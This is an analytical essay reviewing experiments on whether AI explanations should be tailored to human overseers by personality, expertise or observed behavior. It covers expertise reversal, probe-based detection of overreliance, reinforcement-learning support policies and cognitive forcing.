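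This is decent evidence that personality questionnaires are a poor way to find out which lay users will struggle. It can't show that everyone should get the same explanation, because everyone in the experiment got the same kind. A trait that made no difference to how well people understood highlighted words could still determine who would do better with another kind of explanation. To rule this out, researchers would need to test at least two kinds, which is the second of Pashler's requirements. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one type of explanation, but their skepticism about personalization goes somewhat beyond what their data support.

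*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) has a similar weakness. Its participants used explanations to work out what goal an AI game player was pursuing. A model based on their education and prior knowledge accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, but the paper concludes that no characteristic predicted performance. That conclusion is too strong. A model with several predictors will always explain some variation by chance, but 22% isn't negligible. In any case, the model predicted each person's overall accuracy, not which explanation suited them.

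*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants had different levels of knowledge and experience. Only 5 analyzed whether those differences mattered, and the results of those five conflicted. There is little evidence that tailoring explanations to personal characteristics helps overseers, but few experiments could have detected a benefit.

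### The cost of being wrong about people

When the evidence is this thin, the work involved should probably decide the default. A team has to write and test every extra version of an explanation, then keep it up to date as the AI changes. People underestimate the testing. A team might have 400 test participants, each judging one AI output, and four candidate formats. To find the best format for everyone, it can test each one on 100 people and estimate a catch rate of around 75% to within about 8 or 9 percentage points either way. Finding the best format for each of four personality groups leaves only 25 people per combination of group and format, and the margin grows to about 17 points. Many of the apparent matches between group and format would be noise, and the team would end up giving some overseers a worse explanation.

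Personalization also requires collecting information about each person. Nimmo and colleagues doubt that people would fill in a long questionnaire for a system they use once, though it might be worthwhile for one they use every day. They also suggest that researchers study traits such as age and personality so much because these are easy to collect. Recruitment platforms often supply them along with the participants.

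The system also has to tailor the explanation to the profile successfully. In the agricultural case study in *Mind the Prompt*, independent readers correctly identified the intended audience for 90% of the explanations that a language model had written for AI experts, but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. An explanation could still help its intended reader even if others can't tell whom it was written for, but a team that asks for a non-expert version would want some evidence that the system had produced one.

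Labels can also do harm by themselves. Sun, Norton and Nancekivell (2023), in *Beware the myth*, described two imaginary students to parents and teachers, one who learned visually and one who learned with their hands. The descriptions didn't mention ability, yet parents rated the visual learner as smarter (3.02 against 2.55 on a four-point scale), and so did children aged 6 to 12. In a later experiment, 200 parents and teachers predicted the students' math grades on a ten-point scale, giving the visual learner 7.36 and the hands-on learner 5.82. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on overseers, but a manager who learns that a reviewer gets the "intuitive" version of the explanations might start sending the difficult cases to someone else.

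However, giving everyone the same explanation can waste some people's time. Pashler and colleagues concede that sorting people might be worthwhile without a crossover, if one group benefits from something and the other is unaffected. Suppose a five-minute walkthrough helps half of a team catch more errors and does nothing for the rest. Giving it to everyone would catch as many errors per case as giving it only to the half it helps, but the other half would lose five minutes per case that they might have used to check more outputs. The formula in the first section leaves out this lost time because it includes only results.

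### How far the precedent reaches

The failure of learning styles does not show that all personalization will fail. Pashler and colleagues warn against ruling out even every version of learning styles, since "many have simply not been tested at all." Students also have to remember material after the lesson, whereas overseers usually have the explanation in front of them while they decide. A format that does nothing for memory might still help someone spot a bad step in an argument.

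The same review also describes individual differences that have better evidence than learning styles, mostly in how people respond to different amounts of guidance. Callender and McDaniel had college-age readers study a textbook chapter with or without questions placed in the text. With the questions, readers who have trouble connecting a text into a coherent whole learned more of the material the questions covered. Readers who are good at this gained nothing from the questions and did worse on the material they didn't cover. The study used one chapter in a laboratory, and Pashler and colleagues say it needs replicating.

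In some experiments, the best amount of guidance depended on personality. Students who believed that success depended on their own actions learned more with less guidance, while those who attributed success to outside forces learned more with a lot of it. Pashler and colleagues call this evidence modest, and several of the results were only marginally significant. Still, it is a more promising lead than giving some people pictures and others words. It suggests that if overseers do need different explanations, they are more likely to need different amounts of help than different media. This fits with the one exception that even these skeptics treat as beyond dispute, that the best way to teach people depends on what they already know.

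## The case for adjusting to what the overseer knows

People who hold this position would adjust explanations to how much an overseer already knows about the case in front of her, not to her personality. They would give a beginner background and worked steps, and leave these out for an expert. Supporters have a theory of why this should work. They also have something supporters of learning styles lack, which is a large body of experiments in which the best version for one group is the wrong version for another.

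### Why the same explanation costs people different amounts

Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Kalyuga, 2018) cites Cowan's 2001 estimate that working memory has room for only about four items. Long-term memory stores knowledge in organized structures called schemas, and a person can bring a whole schema into working memory as a single item. For example, someone who knows the answer to 25 × 4 will find 25 × 25 × 4 much easier.

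Two kinds of load take up working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, and it grows with the number of things a person has to consider together. A pharmacist checking a dose, for example, has to weigh the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines against one another. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If a diagram's explanation is both printed and read aloud, people put effort into comparing the two versions and have less left for the task.

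Now take a case with six facts that matter only in combination. A beginner has to hold all six, which is too many, so he loses track of some or resorts to trial and error. A worked explanation that takes him through the facts a few at a time makes the case manageable. An expert recognizes the six facts as one familiar pattern. If she also reads the explanation, she has to match each step against what she already knows. With invented numbers:

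| Items to hold at once | No explanation | Worked explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 3 |
| Expert | 1 | 4 |

If working memory has room for four items, the explanation brings the beginner's load within that limit but uses up all of the expert's spare capacity. The steps make up for a schema that the beginner lacks, so they are redundant for the expert, who already has it.

Experts may find it hard to skip an explanation they don't need. Kalyuga describes an experiment in which Oksa and colleagues gave people extracts from Shakespeare, either alone or with a modern translation and notes after each line. Novices learned more with the notes, while Shakespeare experts did better without them and reported a higher mental load when they had them. The experts couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations. But these notes were embedded in the text, and an explanation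 in a separate panel would presumably be easier to ignore.

### The crossover that learning styles lack

Support that helps beginners learn can hinder students who already know the subject, a pattern researchers call the expertise reversal effect. In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled 60 studies of it, with 176 effects and 5,924 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary of the meta-analysis for teachers, students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less (d = −0.428). These effects would move a typical beginner from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and a typical knowledgeable student from the 50th to about the 33rd.

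In Ge's grammar experiment, tailoring failed the previous section's test because the benefit of getting one's own version (*k*) was smaller than the general advantage of one version (*m*). For the amount of support, *k* is 0.47 and *m*, the general advantage of more support, is only 0.04, so tailoring passes. In a group that is half beginners and half experts, giving each person the right amount of support would beat the best single version by about 0.21 standard deviations.

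That figure assumes that the designer sorts everyone correctly and that nobody falls between novice and expert. Most people do, and Kalyuga notes that when the gap in knowledge is narrow, help meant for novices may not harm people who know more. Learning and the Brain reports that the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, adds that helping novices has a stronger effect than withholding help from experts. On these averages, a designer who can't tell beginners from experts should give everyone the extra support if more than about 46% of them are beginners.

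One classroom experiment is especially relevant because it tested explanations specifically. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) had 93 students learn data analysis from a text and a computer program, with or without explanations. To create "experts," the researchers gave randomly chosen students an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations, so the groups differed in what they had just read rather than in talent or personality. The reversal did not appear when students only had to remember what they had learned, but it did when they had to apply it to new problems, which is closer to what an overseer does.

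### Does the reversal appear with AI explanations?

The closest result to a full reversal comes from a Minecraft study. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had 30 people build a house three times with an AI teammate that fetched and crafted materials. Players had either no explanation of the AI's behavior, a short phrase about its current decision, or a decision tree that showed how it chose its actions. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their speeds when building alone fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

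Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with either the decision tree or no explanation. Experts took longer when they had explanations. The best choice would therefore be the phrase for novices and no explanation for experts. In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game instead of playing it, and both kinds of explanation helped them understand the teammate's decisions. So the explanations were informative, but they probably slowed the experts by taking up their attention.

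This is thin evidence for oversight. Paleja and colleagues formed the two groups after looking at the data, the groups were tiny, and the experts' slowdown was barely significant (a t-statistic of 2.09). The study measured building time and didn't require anyone to notice a mistake. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) ran a follow-up study with experienced gamers, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They also saw a trend toward worse performance with explanations, but neither that trend nor the differences in cognitive load were significant. If explanations do slow skilled players down, overloaded working memory may not be the reason. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that the explanations interrupted the players' coordination with the AI.

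*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a more realistic test, in which 223 physicians reviewed chest X-rays that came with a suggested diagnosis. On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. The arrows improved accuracy by 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.12). Neither group did worse on average, so there was no reversal. Radiologists were right so often that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

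But the suggested diagnosis was always correct, and Gaube and colleagues scored physicians as accurate whenever they agreed with it. Arrows that made people more willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, would have produced the same result. In an earlier study that used the same cases, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice.

Other medical experiments don't show a consistent advantage for experts or non-experts. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, counted nine studies in which AI help improved both groups' performance about equally, six in which non-experts gained more, and two in which experts did. Those studies tested AI help in general, not how much explanation came with it. Specialists can also gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists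 scored 79.9% with an AI's verdicts alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Still, 20 of them did worse with the explanations, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment with 116 clinicians, found no significant gain in accuracy. Too much detail can burden even clinicians. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care and found that the most complex version raised mental demand.

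Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, directly examined error-catching by asking 96 English speakers to judge an AI's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were familiar and half were in Kannada, an Indian script. Each reading came with three similar images from the AI's training data as an explanation. Leaving out neutral ratings, participants recognized 77% of the AI's errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. They recognized correct readings more often, nearly 100% of the time for familiar digits and 90% for Kannada.

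The same people judged both scripts, so personality and thinking style can't account for this 34-point gap. Kannada digits might be harder to tell apart, though Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images for similarity. Everyone got the same kind of explanation, so the experiment shows who needs more help but not what help would work. Ford and Keane suggest showing non-experts how much each digit can vary from writer to writer. This is sensible because the participants lacked that knowledge, and more examples of the kind they already had might not have supplied it.

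### More explanation is not always more help

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, concludes that experts usually gain more from AI explanations than novices do. This looks like the opposite of the classroom finding, but differences in what the explanations contain can at least partly reconcile the two. A worked example in a lesson supplies the knowledge a beginner is missing, whereas many AI explanations assume the reader already has it. For example, a highlighted shadow on a scan is little use to someone who doesn't know what the shadow could be.

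Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which participants with no expertise in lending made investments with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some participants also read why each factor mattered, which gave them knowledge they lacked. These participants made fewer risky investments than the others, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less.

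Longer explanations for beginners also need to avoid clutter. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot model. They estimated cognitive load from signs in the transcripts, such as abrupt changes of subject. Extraneous load was associated with worse work about three times as strongly as intrinsic load, and the association was stronger for less experienced people. Those people also gained more from using the AI's content. The study is correlational, and people who are already struggling may well produce more disorganized conversations. But the findings fit the theory, since people with fewer schemas have less spare capacity for sorting through a messy reply.

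Experts don't necessarily want less explanation than novices. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices tended to rate explanations more favorably than experts did (p = 0.082), and experts were more critical of missing detail. An expert doesn't need background she already has, but she may want more detail about how the AI reached a particular verdict.

### One flagged code change, explained twice

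Suppose an AI code reviewer recommends blocking a change to a website's invoice page. The old code looked up invoices by number. The new code opens whatever file the visitor's browser requests, so a visitor could ask for a file outside the invoice folder, such as a list of passwords. Security specialists call this attack path traversal. The overseer, who may be a security specialist or a general programmer, has to decide whether to block the change.

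| Part of the explanation | Security specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Block; 80% confident | Identical |
| Evidence | The changed lines and the line that opens the file | Identical |
| What the AI did not check | Whether an earlier step already rejects suspicious file names | Identical |
| Background | The term "path traversal" | Two sentences on how the attack works |
| Worked steps | Removed, but one click away | One malicious file name, followed from the browser to the stolen file |
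| How to test the claim | Removed, but one click away | A request to try on a test copy of the site, and what each result would mean |

The rows that are the same for both readers contain everything that could show the AI to be wrong. Cutting the line about what the AI didn't check would make either reader less likely to catch a false alarm. The other rows contain general knowledge, which a specialist presumably already has.

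The labels at the top of the table are less reliable than they look. The generalist is the expert on the program and may have written the earlier step that determines whether the flag is correct. The specialist knows the attack best but may never have seen this company's code, so she might need a map of it that the generalist could do without.

Kalyuga warns that "expertise" in this research means narrow knowledge of a particular kind of task, not professional standing. Ford and Keane cite work by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint examiners beat novices at matching fingerprints but did no better with upside-down faces. Knowledge can even differ from one question to the next, as it did for the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study. The system in *ExPerT* (2026) therefore estimates a user's expertise separately for each query, from wording and typing behavior. It reorganizes the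 material to make it less abstract for novices and explains it more formally to experts. Estimating expertise for each query fits the theory better than using a profile based on job title.

### Learning a subject and catching an error

The strongest evidence for this position is about learning, which differs from oversight in an important way. Oksa's Shakespeare experts did worse because they kept checking the notes against their own understanding. That checking is a distraction in a lesson, but it is an overseer's job. A specialist who compares an AI's reasoning with her own knowledge may be slower and more tired, but she is also more likely to find a flaw. The reversal effect is therefore a good reason to remove background that an expert already knows, but a poor reason to hide the AI's reasoning about the case from her.

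Expertise doesn't fully protect people from bad explanations. The participants in Ford and Keane's experiment had been reading ordinary digits since childhood, but they still failed to recognize 23% of the AI's errors on them. In an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, also with familiar digits, people who saw similar examples judged the AI's errors to be less wrong than did people who saw no explanation. Designers who assume that specialists don't need help will leave some of these errors uncorrected.

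Beginners face a worse version of the same problem. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues gave people a short bird identification test, then had them identify twelve birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI's answer could be right with a wrong explanation, or wrong with a right one, so the experiment could separate the effects of the two. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy in this experiment, particularly among non-experts. It also describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations also left people worse at the task when they later did it alone.

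The people who most need extra explanation are the least able to tell when it's wrong. If the AI under review also writes the background for beginners, one misunderstanding could lead it to both a bad verdict and background that makes the verdict look reasonable. It would be safer to take the background from a source independent of the AI, such as a reference guide checked by a specialist or a test the overseer can run herself.

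## The case for adjusting to how the overseer behaves

People who hold the fourth position would adjust the AI's support to what an overseer does while she works, rather than to a questionnaire or job title that describes her beforehand. If she accepts a wrong answer that she could easily have caught, the system might stop showing her the AI's answer until she has given her own. This wouldn't require finding out whether she was tired, bored or new to this kind of case.

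Supporters argue that behavior is a more direct guide than personality, because a trait might predict that someone will accept wrong outputs, while behavior shows whether they do. Behavior also changes with the task and the day, so a system that keeps monitoring it could detect when a careful person stops being careful. Most of the experiments in this section come from a group of Harvard researchers that includes Siddharth Swaroop, Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos. The experiments mostly varied whether and when people saw the AI's advice, not how the explanation was written, so they test personalized support more than personalized explanations.

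### Is overreliance stable enough to act on?

In Swaroop's experiments, participants play a doctor trying to treat as many sick aliens as possible in a 20-minute shift. Each alien is a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and a set of rules that determine which medicines would work. Some aliens have two workable medicines, one of which treats more symptoms. In the later experiments, the AI recommends a medicine and gives a short explanation. It recommends the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Accepting a weaker or wrong medicine counts as overreliance.

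In two experiments from 2024, with 159 and 316 people, how much people overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session predicted how much they did in the second half. Personality predicted it only marginally. People who rarely overrelied were slower but more accurate than those who often did. Swaroop and his coauthors suggested that the two groups needed different support, but they hadn't yet tested this.

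Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, aimed to identify within a few minutes which people over-rely on AI. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong, but a system can plant probe questions, which pair a case whose answer the designers already know with a deliberately wrong recommendation. It can then count how many of these recommendations a person accepts. Airports use a similar method to keep baggage screeners alert.

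In the first of the 2025 experiments, 147 people got a probe at every fourth alien during the first ten minutes. The probes were easy puzzles for some people and hard ones for others. As Swaroop and colleagues had predicted, easy probes were better at distinguishing overreliers from everyone else, because most people rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard. Failing an easy probe therefore suggests that someone isn't checking. It is weak evidence of whether she would recognize a subtle error if she did check, because that depends on her knowledge.

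After two easy probes, software predicted with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the more overreliant half of participants. Adding response times, general agreement with the AI and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

The 92% figure is probably too high. It appears to come from about 37 people, because only a quarter of participants got the best kind of probe. The software was also predicting overreliance during the same ten minutes that contained the probes. By a rough calculation, the probes supplied about half of the bad advice people saw in that time, so the software was partly predicting an average from numbers used to calculate it.

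The second experiment, with 526 people, is a fairer test because it measured performance after the two probes. The probes were planted errors that together took about six minutes. Among people who then got a random mix of support, those labeled overreliers based on the probes scored 10 percentage points below the AI's own accuracy, while the others scored 9 points above it.

Personality was a much worse guide to who would overrely. In the first experiment, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness. In the second, neither difference was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable and less neurotic. They also scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider opinions other than one's own. That result was strong, but only the second experiment measured the trait. A designer who built a system around the first experiment's personality results would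 have had to rebuild it after the second.

### What happened when the support changed

Swaroop and colleagues used data from 2024 to write a policy for each group, which set what support to give in each situation. Overreliers saw the AI's advice at the start when the AI was certain and got no advice when it was uncertain. Other participants saw the advice at the start except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. On those, they had to answer before seeing it, a form of "cognitive forcing".

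After two probes, the second experiment randomly assigned people to their own group's policy, the other group's policy, advice at the start of every puzzle, or a random mix. Giving people the other group's policy tests whether matching the policy to the person matters, as the borrowed profiles did in Munduku and Negre's experiment. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points, with half marks for choosing the weaker medicine.

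| Support | Overreliers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Policy written for overreliers | +3 | +8 |
| Policy written for the others | −3 | +5 |
| Advice first, every time | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Overreliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any other. For the other participants, no policy was significantly better or worse than the rest. Across all participants, personalized support did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.11).

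Swaroop and colleagues conclude that personalizing helps overreliers. The table supports a simpler recommendation: give everyone the policy written for overreliers. It was the best policy for overreliers, and the other participants scored 3 points higher with it than with the policy meant for them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but tailoring would help only if the other participants did better with their own policy, and there is no sign that they did. If about 45% of people are overreliers, as in this experiment, the average person would score 4.1 points above the AI with tailoring and 5.8 points above it if everyone got the overreliers' policy. Even the best pairing in the table, which gives the other participants advice first every time, would add only about half a point to the 5.8.

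The other participants were also faster with the overreliers' policy. They took 39.8 seconds per alien, compared with 50.6 with their own policy, so they could treat about a quarter more patients in a shift. They also rated the overreliers' policy much more helpful.

The smaller first experiment, which switched policies halfway through the shift, is less favorable to this reading. The other participants scored 3 points higher than the AI under their own policy and the same as the AI under the overreliers' policy. But the standard errors were about 4 points each, so this is weak evidence of a crossover.

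### How adapting can change the behavior it relies on

In the second experiment, the tailored policy had the side effect of making careful participants, as classified by the probes, more likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations. They accepted 41% of them, compared with 18% for similar people who got the random mix. In the first experiment, careful people had accepted about 22% under every policy.

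Swaroop and colleagues think the difference lies in what people had seen earlier. In the first experiment, everyone spent ten minutes with a random mix of support, and careful people learned to verify the AI's answers. In the second, the policy took over after about six minutes, before that habit had formed. Some people went on to verify the advice, some ignored it and others accepted it. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation needs its own test, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to classify people once and keep the label. Supporters of this position say that behavior changes, yet the system in this experiment fixed each person's label after two probes and never checked it again.

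A better design would keep planting occasional probes, but each one takes time away from real cases, and someone has to make sure that no planted error leads to a real action. Overseers may also learn to recognize the probes. Swaroop and colleagues point out that a doctor would know if a patient was fake. An overseer who sees a strange output might also assume it's a drill and ignore a real failure.

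### Learning a policy from people's decisions

A designer can have software learn which support leads to the best decisions instead of writing rules by hand. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. "Offline" means that it learned from decisions people had already made, so it didn't have to experiment on people while they worked.

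Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. Daniel, for example, wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the participant chooses either pilates, tai chi and yoga, or running, dancing and rope skipping. When the AI was right, its explanation gave the relevant fact, that pilates supports flexibility. When it was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant, for example that running makes a person work as hard as he can.

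Before each decision, the software looked up the current situation, which researchers call the state. It had five parts:

- whether the participant was low or high in need for cognition
- which of four factors decided the case (intensity, goal, medical condition or safety)
- whether the AI was right
- whether the participant had got at least 60% of earlier cases involving that factor right
- how well the participant had done on three questions at the start

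There are 64 states, because there are four possible factors and every other variable has two values. In each state, the software could give no help, show only the explanation, show the recommendation and explanation together, or offer both behind a button.

The reward after each decision was:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it wasn't. d is scored the same way, but for a later question on the same factor, answered by the participant without help. A λ of 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and a λ of 1 rewards only learning.

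To collect data, Buçinca and colleagues gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help on 24 cases each. The software then went through these decisions 200 times, updating a score Q for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the gap between what happened and what the software predicted. The software adjusts its score by a small fraction, α, of that gap. The term with γ adds the value of the best action in the next state, s′, so an action's score also reflects what it makes possible later. Once the scores stop changing much, the policy is to take the highest-scoring action in each state.

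For the accuracy policy, Buçinca and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0. This removes the future from the formula, so each score is roughly the share of people who decided correctly when they got that help in that state. The policy is close to a lookup table of these success rates, with little data behind each entry. The 3,408 decisions cover 256 combinations of state and action, or about 13 per combination.

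### Did the gain come from personalization?

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies on 316 people and then on another 964. In the first test, people high in need for cognition made 75% of decisions correctly with the accuracy policy, compared with 67% for those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. For people low in the trait, the figures were 70% and 65%. In the larger test, the accuracy policy also beat both always showing only the explanation and choosing the help at random. With it, people low in need for cognition made 77% of decisions correctly, above the AI's own 73%.

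But none of this shows that personalization helped, because everyone assigned to a learned policy got the version for their own level of need for cognition. The experiment also had no version that ignored need for cognition.

Matching the policy to a person's need for cognition seems to have mattered little for accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues shuffled the need-for-cognition labels among participants 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. About 10% of these random groupings produced accuracy policies that differed more than the real ones did (p = 0.10). The test doesn't prove that the best policies are the same for both groups, but the differences they found were small in practice. When the AI was right, both groups mostly got the recommendation with its explanation. When it was wrong, people high in the trait mostly got no help, while people low in it got either no help or a button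 they seldom pressed.

A simpler explanation for the gain is that the policy's input included whether the AI was actually correct. This was one of the five parts of the state, where it stood in for the AI's uncertainty, and the software used it to hide bad advice. The fixed kinds of help and the random mix didn't have this information. Swaroop and colleagues' policies had the same advantage, because they treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong.

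No real oversight system has a signal this good. If one did, it could correct the errors itself, and the overseer wouldn't have to find them. Both papers acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, and Buçinca and colleagues defend it as a way to keep other influences out of the experiment. The 2026 journal version, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has the same two tests and the same limitation. Harvard's engineering school announced the work as evidence that recommendations which adjust to individual users could combat overreliance, but the results are much better evidence for adjusting to the AI's likely mistakes.

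An imperfect signal could make personalization more useful, which is probably the best argument that supporters have left. Suppose that the AI is right in half of the cases it marks as uncertain. With invented numbers, the share of those cases that people judge correctly might be:

| | AI's advice shown | AI's advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Overrelier | 50% | 60% |
| Careful checker | 70% | 60% |

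The overrelier copies the AI and does as well as the AI. The careful checker gets some benefit from good advice and rejects much of the bad. A team split evenly between the two scores 60% if everyone sees the advice or no one does, and 65% if the choice is tailored to each person. These experiments could easily have missed such a difference in which choice is better for each type, because they hid advice only when it was certainly wrong, which takes nothing useful away from the careful checker. Rerunning them with a realistic, error-prone confidence score would show whether the difference exists.

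Hiding uncertain advice could also backfire if the confidence score is unreliable. People who only see acceptable advice have little reason to check it, and they would be badly prepared for wrong advice with a high confidence score.

### A trait that changed the policy without improving the result

The policy for learning did depend on need for cognition. Only about 2 of the 1,000 random groupings produced learning policies that differed more than those from the real grouping (p = 0.002). People low in the trait more often got the explanation alone, which leaves them to work out the answer. For people high in it, the best choice was more often the recommendation and explanation together.

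Need for cognition clearly affected which policy the software chose for learning, but choosing by it did not reliably help anyone. In the first test, people low in need for cognition scored 66% on later questions after using the learning policy and 56% after using the accuracy policy. But similar people who always saw the recommendation and explanation scored 64%, not significantly different from 66%. In the larger test, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any alternative.

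In the larger test, people low in need for cognition who always got only the explanation scored 66% on later questions, compared with 58% for those who also saw the recommendation. But when the AI was wrong, they were wrong 76% of the time, compared with 59%. The AI's choice still influenced them, perhaps because a sentence praising running makes that choice fairly obvious. A team that wants its overseers to build skill may therefore have to accept more missed errors in the meantime, or train them on cases that don't matter.

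### Following one person, or one moment

The Harvard policies sort people into two groups. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead learn a policy for each person, starting with no information about them. Their tool, Modiste, uses a contextual bandit, a simpler method related to the one above. Modiste tries different kinds of support, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts, and increasingly chooses the kinds that have worked for that person on similar cases.

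A system that adjusts to how overseers behave doesn't need to label them. Someone who judges biology questions well and legal questions badly could get help only with the legal ones. Bhatt and colleagues used simulated decision makers to work out which patterns of expertise make an individual policy for giving help better than one for the whole population, then ran experiments with people. If everyone is weak on legal questions, though, a policy learned from the whole group would give the same help sooner, because the system wouldn't have to learn about that weakness again with each new person.

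The system also needs data on whether each decision was right. That's easy to get with test questions, but an overseer may wait months to learn whether she was right to approve a loan, and she may never learn whether she was right to reject one. Probes with known answers could provide some of this data, but they would require planting more errors.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) adapts the AI's explanations to a person's current level of trust. When trust is low, the AI explains why its answer could be right, and when trust is high, it explains why the answer could be wrong. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced overreliance and underreliance combined by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

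This is a modest form of personalization. The same rule applies to everyone, and the same person can get either explanation within an hour, so it is less likely to label someone wrongly. But high trust isn't always a mistake. If the AI deserves that trust, showing people arguments against a correct answer could lead them to reject the answer. A reasonable alternative is to show everyone the arguments on both sides every time, as Palod and colleagues did with exam questions, which requires no estimate of trust.

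### Letting overseers choose

A designer could avoid this inference by putting the explanation behind a button that people press when they want it. This respects their judgment and saves time on cases they find easy. When Buçinca and colleagues offered this option, people high in need for cognition opened the AI's advice 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people low in it.

Many students in the tutoring experiment by Conati's group also did not open the optional explanations. Whether people click a button depends partly on their willingness to make an extra effort, and nothing suggests that the people who skipped the AI's advice were the ones who didn't need it.

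Skipping advice can protect people when the AI is wrong, because they can't be misled by a recommendation they never open. That is probably why the accuracy policy offered the button to people low in need for cognition in those cases. For them, it worked much like hiding the advice. But they would be just as likely to skip the advice when it contained a fact they were missing.

Letting overseers choose whether to open more of an explanation therefore seems safe for background and extra detail, since those who don't click lose little. But it is a poor way to deliver a warning. If the AI failed to check something that could reverse its verdict, overseers who click only one time in five would usually not find out.

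## Do overseers catch more errors with the explanations they like?

A designer who lets overseers choose how much of an explanation to open could also let them choose its format. Each overseer would rate a few formats, and the system would keep showing her the one she liked best. This would take little effort, but it helps oversight only if people like the explanations that help them catch errors.

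The answer matters more to some of the four positions than to others. Much of the evidence for matching explanations to thinking style consists of ratings, so it loses most of its value if ratings don't predict performance. Designers who adjust explanations to an overseer's mistakes can ignore her ratings. Those who would give everyone the same explanation still have to decide whether to choose it by surveying overseers or by testing them.

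### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reviewed experiments in which explanations mostly failed to help people notice an AI's bad reasoning and reject its recommendations. Early researchers in explainable AI had hoped explanations would do this. When the AI was wrong, people with explanations still decided worse on average than people with no AI. Buçinca and her coauthors suggest that people rarely work through each explanation, because that takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

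Their remedy was cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people as they decide so that they have to think for themselves. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs in the same way. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but on a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

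When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI at all. Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. But it made no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57% against 56%), so people must have been right less often on the meals where the AI was correct, by about 5 percentage points on a rough calculation from these figures.

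People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Having no AI was by far the least popular option (3.13). People also found it the hardest, but they did best without AI on the meals that the AI got wrong.

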